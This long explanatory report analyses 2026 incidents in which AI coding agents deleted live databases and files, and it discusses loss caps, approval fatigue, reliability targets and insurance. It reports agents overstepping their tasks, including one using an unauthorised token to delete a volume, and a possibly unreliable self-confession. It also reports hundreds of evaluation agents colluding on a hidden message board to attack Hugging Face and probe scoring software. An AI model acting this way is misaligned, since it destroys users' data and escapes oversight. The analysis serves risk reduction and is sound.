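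The accounts even disagree about what the agent was asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says that the agent was optimising infrastructure and misunderstood an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains no such instruction, and Abdelwahab also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database. An agent that deletes too much during a clean-up has misjudged the limits of its task, but in Crane's account the agent added the deletion to its task on its own.

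The full recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the contents of a live database with an ordinary database command asked for the same recovery. Someone replied that the two cases were very different because Railway keeps a snapshot for when a whole volume disappears. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database without deleting the volume, the loss might have been permanent.

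### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as testimony and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing". Business Today remarks that, surprisingly, the agent did not hallucinate.

A model writes a confession as it writes any other text, by predicting what should follow the conversation so far. That conversation included the agent's commands and the rules it had been given, so the agent could correctly report that no check came before the deletion. It had much less evidence for why it chose to delete the volume, unless it had written down its reasoning at the time. A model that tends to agree with upset users might produce a similar confession whatever the cause of the deletion.

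The details give some reason for caution. In its confession, the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and admits to breaking it. The rule's author would clearly have hated what the agent did, but deleting a storage volume at a hosting company isn't a Git command, so a model could have followed the rule literally and still deleted the volume.

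The agent also wrote in its confession that it expected the deletion to affect only staging, and that it didn't check whether the two environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a job in staging led the agent to a volume with live data. If staging and the live system shared one volume, an engineer in a hurry might have made the same mistake. The agent deserves more of the blame if there were separate volumes and it picked the wrong one. We can't tell from the confession which happened, but Railway's records could presumably show it.

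Experiments would be better evidence of the cause. A developer could recreate the job on a copy of the system, run the agent a few hundred times, and change one thing at a time, such as the volume's label or the wording of the rules. If the agent stopped deleting volumes labelled "live", that would support the explanation in the confession.

### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had reset the live database of a personal website. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

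The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, to compare two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a folder of saved instructions. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The folder was out of date and had no instructions for two of the tables, so those were missing from the rebuilt database.

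The agent put the wrong address in one setting. Its environment supplied the write access, the outdated folder and a tool that wiped any database it was given. A safeguard that searched for words such as "delete" or "drop" would probably have let the command through, because the command's name suggests only a comparison. Rahman and colleagues found the same weakness in simple pattern searches in benchmark runs.

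In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that such catastrophes are failures of tools and not really of agents. The post is part of a series about a new version of Prisma, so he has a commercial reason to blame older tools. His argument fits this incident well, since one wrong address was enough to wipe everything, but it fits PocketOS less well, since the agent there went looking for a token that nobody had given it.

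The loss was modest. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The same mistake at PocketOS would have affected rental firms across the country.

In an earlier case, as with PocketOS, news of the deletion spread before news of the recovery. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, said that an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the data had been restored, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

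### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing old stock-options data. The agent had instructions to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went well. In the eleventh, while replacing an old test copy with a new one, the agent deleted 48,218 live files along with the old copy.

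The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the developer's live files. The agent wrote a script to delete the old test copy and tried to stop the script from following links out of the folder. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, that precaution covered symbolic links, a related feature, but not junctions. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the test copy.

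This is a real example of a check that fails in the situation it is needed for. The agent would have passed a test of whether it guards against links before deleting a folder. The script would have worked correctly on most folders, because most contain no junctions.

The deletion also destroyed most of the project's Git history, which the developer kept on the same computer. Git could still list 7,221 file names but could not restore their contents. Many of the more than 1,400 replies on Reddit mocked the developer for not having a copy elsewhere. Keeping one is fair advice, but the lack of a copy only made the loss worse and does not explain why the agent deleted the files.

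A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had lost his home directory, with 700 GB of data, during a test of a safeguard against deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had asked Claude for a script to remove temporary files left behind by other agents. The test gave the script some dangerous targets, including the home directory, and the script correctly identified them as dangerous. But the test's clean-up step used the same variable name as the test itself, so it deleted the home directory.

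Before the test, the software around the model had classified the work as risky and switched to an older model. Tom's Hardware suggests that the newer one might have caught the mistake. That is possible, but nobody appears to have tested it, and one incident can't show whether the switch made a difference. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, logs and other sources.

Agents from other companies appear in similar reports. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes losing about 240 GB after asking it to move some source code to another drive. The user had redirected several standard Windows folders to that drive. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity says the agent wiped a whole database while trying to fix a login problem. The agent explained that it had been resetting a password, but this account has the same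 weakness as the PocketOS confession because it came from the AI.

### Hundreds of agents at once

In each of these cases, one agent harmed one project or company, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation.

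METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. But if each agent in that situation had an independent 58% chance, about 700 would have joined. The number alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents influenced one another. They ran in the same evaluation, so many might have behaved alike even without contact.

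The message board is better evidence of influence, because it gave the agents a way to share ideas and results. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers. The scoring was relevant to every agent in the evaluation, so one agent's discovery could be useful to hundreds. The shared goal and the messages probably reinforced each other.

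If one agent's discovery can spread to the others, 1,200 runs without a failure are closer to a single trial than to 1,200 independent ones, and a single trial can't rule out even a high failure rate. An operator who runs many agents at once would need to test many whole groups of them, which takes far more runs.

The incident is weak evidence about how often agents would attack anything during office work, because the evaluation tested hacking. How the behaviour spread is more widely relevant. When a company's agents share a code repository or a chat service, they can pass on bad ideas through it. If one agent writes in a shared file that a certain table is safe to delete, the next hundred agents may read it.

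The reports on the Hugging Face incident are also much better evidence than most accounts of deletions. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident, as well as OpenAI, which had reason to protect its reputation. Nobody outside PocketOS, Cursor and Railway seems to have examined the April deletion in a comparable way.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five deletions for which the reports give both the agent's mistake and the outcome.

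| Case in 2026 | What the agent did | What made the loss worse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Deleted a live volume during a staging job | Broad token, instant deletion, backups on the same volume | The hosting company restored the data |
| Personal website, July | Gave a tool the address of the live database | Direct write access, outdated saved instructions | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of it |
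| Home directory, August | Ran a clean-up step on a protected folder | No daily backup | The developer recovered most of it |
| Stock-options files, September | Deleted live files through folder links | Project history on the same computer | No recovery reported |
| Lecture notes, November | Deleted the originals during a page-number check | The agent could change the originals | The owner restored them from Dropbox |

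In the last case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports.

In all five cases, the agent could destroy far more than its job required. The copies that survived best were stored where the deletion couldn't reach them, such as Railway's off-site backups and Baude's files in Dropbox. At PocketOS and in the September case, the nearest copies were stored in the same place as the originals and were lost with them.

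Several of the agents also confused two things that looked alike or had the same name. One mistook a live database for a disposable one, another mistook a link for a folder, and in a third case one variable name had two uses. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case in which the staging copy and the live database shared a name. Most of these deletions happened during repairs or clean-ups, when deleting things is normal, so the dangerous command didn't look out of place.

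Not all of the agents disregarded instructions. At PocketOS, the agent used a token without permission. In the July incident, the agent used access that the developer had given it. In September, the agent tried to follow an instruction to leave the live files alone, but the safeguard it wrote was inadequate. Training an agent to respect restrictions might therefore have prevented the PocketOS deletion but done little to prevent the other two.

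Human approval didn't always prevent damage either. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one unused worktree, a separate working copy of a project. The agent suggested a wider clean-up, and he approved it without much thought. Thirty seconds later, it had deleted all 29 of his active worktrees, along with the changes he hadn't saved to Git.

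In July, September and November, the agent stopped and told its user that it had destroyed something. The cases therefore don't consistently support Abdelwahab's argument that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person stops and asks for help. Users who hear about a deletion at once have a better chance of recovering the files, but these reports came too late to prevent any of the deletions. The reports are also consistent with Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents rarely acknowledged the risk of an unsafe action, since an agent can recognise damage afterwards without having seen the danger beforehand.

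The reports provide little evidence about whether long runs are more dangerous, and they can't settle the dispute about hazard rates. The September deletion came in the last of 11 jobs, which might suggest that the hazard rate rises over time. But the July agent wiped the database within ten minutes, and most reports omit how long the agent had been working.

### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

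One incident is enough to show that a failure mechanism is possible. The September case shows that a guard against symbolic links can miss junctions, and a tester can add junctions to the next simulation without knowing how common they are. To estimate a failure rate, the tester would also need the number of runs without failures and the share of failures that people report.

Suppose 20 people a year publicly report that an agent wiped a live database. If agents make a billion relevant runs a year and one victim in ten reports it, the rate is one wipe per 5 million runs. If they make 10 million runs and one victim in a thousand reports it, the rate is one per 500. Both rates fit the 20 reports, although the second is 10,000 times the first.

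Longer lists of incidents still don't give a failure rate, because the number of runs behind them is unknown. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, while Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 81 events in which an agent's own action caused actual harm. The counts may differ because of different definitions and searches. Cyera sells a product for protecting companies from their agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

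For the same reason, the reports can't show which company's agents are most dangerous. Claude appears in all five cases in the table, but it may do a large share of this kind of work. Crane lists several earlier deletions by Cursor's agent, including one that destroyed a dissertation, and concludes that the pattern is clear. The list shows that the PocketOS deletion wasn't unique, but it can't establish whether Cursor's agent destroys data more often than its competitors do.

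Dramatic incidents also get more publicity. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. Baude's lost notes made the technology news even though he got them back, probably because he is a well-known professor and the job was so trivial. A company that restored a database table from last night's backup would have no reason to tell anyone, and large companies have good reasons not to disclose worse losses. The published cases could therefore overstate the typical loss and still leave out the largest.

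Several articles may also rest on one person's account. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises a TechRadar article, which summarises a Reddit post that no longer exists. The exact file counts make the story more believable, since someone seems to have read the logs, but outsiders can't check the original post, and articles that repeat it are not additional evidence.

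One of the most expensive losses is also among the least certain to have been caused by an AI agent. In October 2026, the production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*, and its backup system failed. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

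Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director didn't completely rule out a role for AI. Human error and AI could both have played a part if a person gave an agent too much access. TV4 hasn't published the facts needed to decide whether to count this as an agent failure. The raw footage survived, but re-editing it will take months and involve hundreds of people, and TV4 has moved the broadcast from November to 2027.

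Finally, nearly all these reports concern deletions, which people notice quickly because something they need is missing. An agent that scrambles records, as in the invoice example, can do as much damage without anyone noticing for months. By the time customers complained, the company might not connect the errors with the agent, and the failure would never reach a newspaper or an incident database.

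## Giving agents write access: limiting the loss from each failure

An operator who can't measure how often an agent causes disasters can still limit how much each one costs. If N is the number of runs, ε is the true error rate and L is the most that one failed run can cost, then

expected total loss ≤ N × ε × L.

Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 runs a month with an error rate of 1%, and a loss cap prevents any failure from costing more than $5,000. The expected loss is at most 10,000 × 0.01 × $5,000, or $500,000 a month. The actual figure is probably much lower, because most failures cost far less than the cap. This limit holds whatever causes the failures, even if they are correlated, so the company doesn't have to predict the causes.

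A cap on the loss from each failure limits only the average loss. If a faulty model update makes all 10,000 runs in a month fail, the company could still lose $50 million. It therefore also needs to limit its total exposure, for example by letting agents change live data in only 200 runs before somebody checks the results.

| Change to the setup | Limit on expected monthly loss | Largest possible monthly loss |
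|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Error rate cut to 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Loss cap cut to $500 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Check after every 200 runs | $500,000 | $1 million, if the check finds the failures |

The error rate in the formula also has to count runs that passed their tests but did damage. Rahman and colleagues found an irreversible, destructive action in 0.3% to 1.2% of passing benchmark runs. If 1% of the company's runs fail and 1.2% of the rest pass but do damage, the true error rate is about 2.2%, and the limit on the expected loss rises to $1.1 million.

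*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal limit on the total damage from agents that delegate work to other agents. Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and every agent has a damage budget. Before each action, the system refuses it if the score exceeds the remaining budget, and otherwise deducts the score. An agent can never do more damage than the agent that gave it the job. The guarantee depends on scores set in advance, and someone who doesn't know that a storage volume also holds the backups will score it too low. The proof also covers only one chain of delegation, so 10,000 separate runs would need to share a budget to limit their combined damage.

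### What the usual safeguards limit

Most loss caps are ordinary engineering measures that predate AI agents.

| Safeguard | What it limits | How a larger loss could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The data an agent can change | The job itself requires a dangerous command |
| Separate test and live systems | Mistakes in testing, to the test copy | The agent finds a token or a link to the live system |
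| Delayed deletion | Deletions that somebody notices in time | The agent overwrites the data instead |
| Independent, tested backups | The loss, to recent work and the time needed to restore the rest | The same credential covers the backups |
| Trial runs without effect | Nothing changes until somebody accepts the result | The reviewer accepts a harmful change |
| Limits on speed and number of records | Damage before somebody can react | The damage is slow and nobody notices |
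| Gradual extension of access | Losses while the operator knows little about the agent | Wider access creates new conditions |

Credentials often allow more than their names suggest. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an experiment that compares the default setup of several databases with a restricted one. In most of these databases, the default user is a superuser, which can do anything, and some require no login. MongoDB's built-in role for reading and writing also allows dropping a whole collection of records. In Cassandra, permission to modify data includes permission to empty a table.

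Even a carefully restricted credential may not prevent a large loss. In ClickHouse, a credential can block the command that empties a table at once but still allow an agent to delete rows. The invoice job needs that permission because merging two customer records deletes one of them. A faulty script could use it to delete every customer record, so the company also needs to limit how many rows one run can delete.

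Very narrow permissions also have drawbacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an account of a year of agent use inside one organisation. Agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Its solution is to separate reading from writing. The agent can read widely and propose a change, and a second identity with much narrower permissions carries out the approved operation. The agent still shouldn't be able to read everything, since it can leak whatever it reads.

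*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other safeguards. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and analyses the effects in the 207 that describe real harm or a working attack. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the percentages describe reported cases, not everything agents do.

In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, should prevent most of this harm. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running tests that need other files. Some coding tools then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, and after seeing this offer often enough, users turn the sandbox off.

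Delayed deletion would have covered only the 39% of cases in which agents deleted files. In 44% they overwrote or otherwise wrote to files, and in 17% they leaked secrets. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, which suggests that even a delay of a day or two would be useful for deletions.

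Backups matter because 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial). Another 29% took considerable effort to repair. If a company has two backups that fail independently, and each has a 5% chance of being unusable when needed, the chance that both are unusable is 1 in 400. The second backup adds almost no protection against an agent using a credential that can delete both. A company can find out whether 5% is realistic only by regularly practicing restores.

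Zhong and colleagues also built a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did to the files and restore them to an earlier state. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

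YoloFS was tested on only eleven tasks, in a test designed by the people who built it, and it protects only local files. For a database, an engineer can get a similar effect by running the script that merges duplicate customers in a transaction, counting the rows it would delete, and rolling the transaction back. If the script would delete 40,000 rows when there are only 300 duplicate customers, something is wrong.

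Speed limits give people time to react. When a model reached the internet during training in September, a person at OpenAI began reviewing the alert 18 minutes later. An agent limited to deleting 100 records a minute would delete at most 1,800 in that time. Merging the 300 duplicates would take three minutes, so the limit would hardly slow the job.

### Leaks, messages and payments

Restoring a backup can't undo a leak, a sent message or a payment. A company can replace a leaked password, but if an agent publishes customers' addresses, anyone who copied them still has them. The company also can't unsend a message once a customer has read it, and it can recover a completed payment only if the recipient or a bank cooperates.

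Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat the harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that an agent restored to the moment before a payment may write a slightly different payment request, which the bank will treat as new, so the customer pays twice. To avoid this, the operator has to record irreversible actions outside the agent's memory and reuse the recorded result after a restore. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll an agent back.

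These losses need limits that apply before the action. A company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, set a daily spending limit, or let an agent read only the records of the customers it is working on. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two" for preventing attacks, under which an agent may do at most two of the following:

- process input from untrusted sources
- read private data
- communicate with the outside or make important internal changes

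An agent that reads customers' emails and their booking records could then draft a reply but not send it. This limits leaks well but rules out much of what companies want agents to do.

### Approval by habit

Many operators rely on a person to approve dangerous actions. Approval lowers the error rate but not the largest possible loss, because a command approved by mistake does as much damage as one that nobody reviewed.

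Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

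Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. If these rates applied to the company with 10,000 runs, human approval would lower the limit on its expected loss from $500,000 to $432,000, and the classifier would lower it to about $55,000.

Using both the testers and the classifier would have added little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands (5%) that the classifier let through. That is well below their overall refusal rate, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

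The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default. It also looked at real sessions, but only ones its safety systems had already flagged. Among those, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people chose which mode to use and a model graded the harm.

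Surveys suggest that habitual approval is common even among careful developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the others, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

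Developers who had heard of an incident or a worrying practice were more likely than those who hadn't to approve actions without a close look (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't simply due to heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of seven types of action. These findings are self-reported by volunteers who don't represent all developers.

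Letting users write the rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people chose which kinds of action an agent could take without asking, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Agents in this group carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks. The rules allowed 15 of these automatically, and users approved the other 133.

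Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. The paper suggests that each request should show whether the action can be undone. This fits a finding by Wu and colleagues that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands. A request that reads "delete 40,000 customer records, last backup three months old" gives the engineer something to check, whereas a line of code may not.

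Asking for approval less often should help too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which the system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows harmless ones, and asks a person about the rest, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. But even early in a session, about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so fewer requests alone won't make approval reliable.

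The sorting can also go wrong. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a formula for deciding which repairs to a live system an agent can make without asking:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r).

B is how much of the system the repair could affect, B_max is the highest B among the repairs being considered, and r is how easily that type of repair can be undone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on 30 recoveries that people labelled, r is 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. The agent goes ahead if the confidence is at least 0.6.

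The formula compares each repair only with the alternatives, so it does not limit the amount of business at risk. Suppose B is in dollars and the worst repair could affect $10 million of business. A completely irreversible repair that could affect $4 million would score 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and the agent would carry it out without asking. Under a fixed limit below $4 million, the agent would have to ask a person first.

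### How many nines an agent needs

In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy (three to five "nines"). Below that level, they think, it matters too much whether an agent's failures are predictable and fixable. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that accuracy.

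The number of nines of reliability a company needs depends on L, its cap on the loss from each failure. Suppose the company with N = 10,000 runs a month wants to keep its expected loss at or below $10,000 a month. The highest error rate that guarantees this is $10,000 / (N × L).

| Most that one failure can cost | Highest error rate | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| $5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 99.98% |
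| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% |

Three to five nines of reliability are therefore about right for this company if a failure can cost between $1,000 and $100,000. If the loss were capped at $100, an agent that fails once in 100 runs would be reliable enough. Even five nines would not be enough without a cap, because the one failure in 100,000 runs could still be the $10 million disaster.

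Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require a minimum level of reliability before an agent moves from testing to live use. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is practical, but demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000, which is impractical for most companies. A low limit on the loss from each failure is usually easier to verify, because an engineer can log in with the agent's credential and try to delete the backups.

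Whether agents are on track is harder to judge. A straight line through the study's reliability scores would reach 100% in three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. If it took two years to get from 90% to 99%, it would take another six to reach 99.999%. This is a forecast rather than a measured trend, and developers have released stronger models since. OpenAI reports low completion rates for its agents on long research tasks, which supports their doubts, although these rates don't measure how often agents destroy something.

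They are also more lenient towards agents that only assist people, because a person reviews the output. The experiments on approval suggest that they should be only slightly more lenient when an agent asks permission to run commands, since a person who clicks "approve" 97% of the time adds little protection.

### Learning from a limited release

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. It therefore favours giving a few users access, monitoring their use closely, pausing when something goes wrong and turning the failures into new tests, as it did with its long-running model.

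Widening an agent's write access in stages is sensible when the company can afford the first failure. If no run can lose more than $500, a company can let an agent do 1,000 runs and lose at most $500,000, even if every run fails. If those runs cause no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The company could then raise the cap to $5,000 and expect to lose no more than $15 a run on average, provided that wider access doesn't create new ways to fail.

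A limited release is much worse at finding rare disasters. A disaster that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. If it appears and there is no loss cap, the company learns about it by losing $10 million. Some effects outlast the pause, as when other people copied the idea that OpenAI's model had published. Monitoring also has to cover everything the model does, but OpenAI's didn't cover the evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

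### Comparing agents with people

People also delete databases, and a person connected Knight Capital's test component to the real market. One view is therefore that an agent only needs to do less harm than the person who would otherwise do the job, after counting the benefits a company gives up by not using the agent.

Agent B causes a $10 million disaster once in 100,000 runs, an average loss of $100 a run. An engineer who caused the same disaster once in 200,000 jobs would lose the company an average of $50 a job. If the agent saves $60 of the engineer's time per job, the company is on average $10 a job better off with the agent, even though it causes twice as many disasters. A large company could reasonably accept that, but one that $10 million would bankrupt might refuse, because it may not survive long enough to realize the average gain.

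The comparison is right in principle, but hardly anyone has the numbers for it. There seems to be no good count of how many live databases engineers destroy per thousand maintenance jobs. Anthropic's experiment compares people with software as reviewers of an agent's commands, so it doesn't measure how often engineers would run such commands themselves. An engineer who writes a command also knows more about its purpose than one who sees it in a pop-up.

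The benefits are also uncertain. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). These customers may have been more productive to begin with, and a pull request can be worth anything from nothing to millions.

An average failure rate per job also leaves out some differences between agents and people. A thousand agents running the same model might all make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely with a thousand engineers. Agents also do more jobs, so they can cause more disasters even if their disaster rate per job is lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is harder when a reviewer gets fifty requests in an afternoon than when there is one planned change a week.

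### The aviation target

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If agent B's runs last eight hours each, it causes about 1,250 disasters per billion hours. To match the aviation target, it could cause at most one disaster per 125 million runs. The vendor with 52 million runs a year would then have a disaster about every two and a half years, instead of ten a week.

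Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate this low, as Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft software. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, besides the target, aviation uses practices such as certification before service and a culture of reporting incidents. Software developers do much less. Only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do.

For most agents the target is also stricter than necessary. If a plane crash costs $1 billion, one crash per billion hours is an expected loss of $1 an hour. An agent whose worst failure costs $10 million would have the same expected loss with one such failure every 10 million hours, and an agent whose losses are capped at $5,000 would have it with one every 5,000 hours. Money is a poor measure of a crash that kills 200 people. But an agent that can't hurt anyone or lose more than $5,000 doesn't need to be as reliable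 as a plane, though one that controls a power station might.

### What insurers will pay for

Insurance limits how much of a loss the operator bears, but many policies were not written with agents in mind. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for it. National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains that the main one removes injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*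 reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, but few policies contain them so far. Hindustan Times reports that the office's owner, Verisk, is considering further exclusions for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, calls excluding AI a backward step and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

A company that loses its own database would normally claim on its cyber insurance. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not adding exclusions. But most of these policies require a security event, such as a break-in, and it may not count as one when an agent deletes records using a password the company gave it. If an agent attacks another company, the victim's policy may well pay, but Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) warns that the operator's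 cyber policy won't automatically cover the operator's liability.

Munich Re sells an insurance policy written for AI with a limit of up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law notes that some such policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a company that switches to a newer model might lose its cover. An ordinary cyber policy that includes AI may have a much lower limit for AI claims than its headline figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

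The payout can also depend on whether many failures count as one loss under the policy. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 million, with the first $10,000 of each loss excluded, and a faulty model update makes all 10,000 runs fail at $5,000 each. The insurer pays $5 million if the failures count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 10,000 separate losses, because each is below $10,000. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify which failures count as one loss, because courts have argued for years over what counts as a single event.

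They also advise insurers to exclude failures that start with the model's provider, at least for now. An Aon executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims caused by one provider's error. A company whose policy has this exclusion would bear the whole $50 million itself, so its own limit on total exposure matters more.

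Trout and colleagues propose setting the premium by multiplying the average cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusting for the system's design, the industry and the risk of correlated losses. They divide the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin. At a 1% error rate and an average cost of $50 per failure, the company's 10,000 runs a month have an expected loss of $5,000. With a 20% surcharge for correlated losses, no other adjustments and a 20% profit margin, the premium would be $7,500 a month.

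The average cost and the probability are hard to estimate because insurers have few past claims to learn from. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the probability from realistic tests and the worst loss from deliberate attempts to make the agent do damage. Such tests can easily miss a rare disaster, as agent B's tests would, and the premium would then be far too low. Several of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work for a company that specialises in AI insurance and sets a standard for AI agents, so they have an interest in showing that insurers can price the risk.

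They also want insurers to ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, what it can access, and whether the company can show that it can undo a change. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for strong security, including sound backups, and nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. A similar discount for agents would give companies a financial reason to keep their backups out of an agent's reach.
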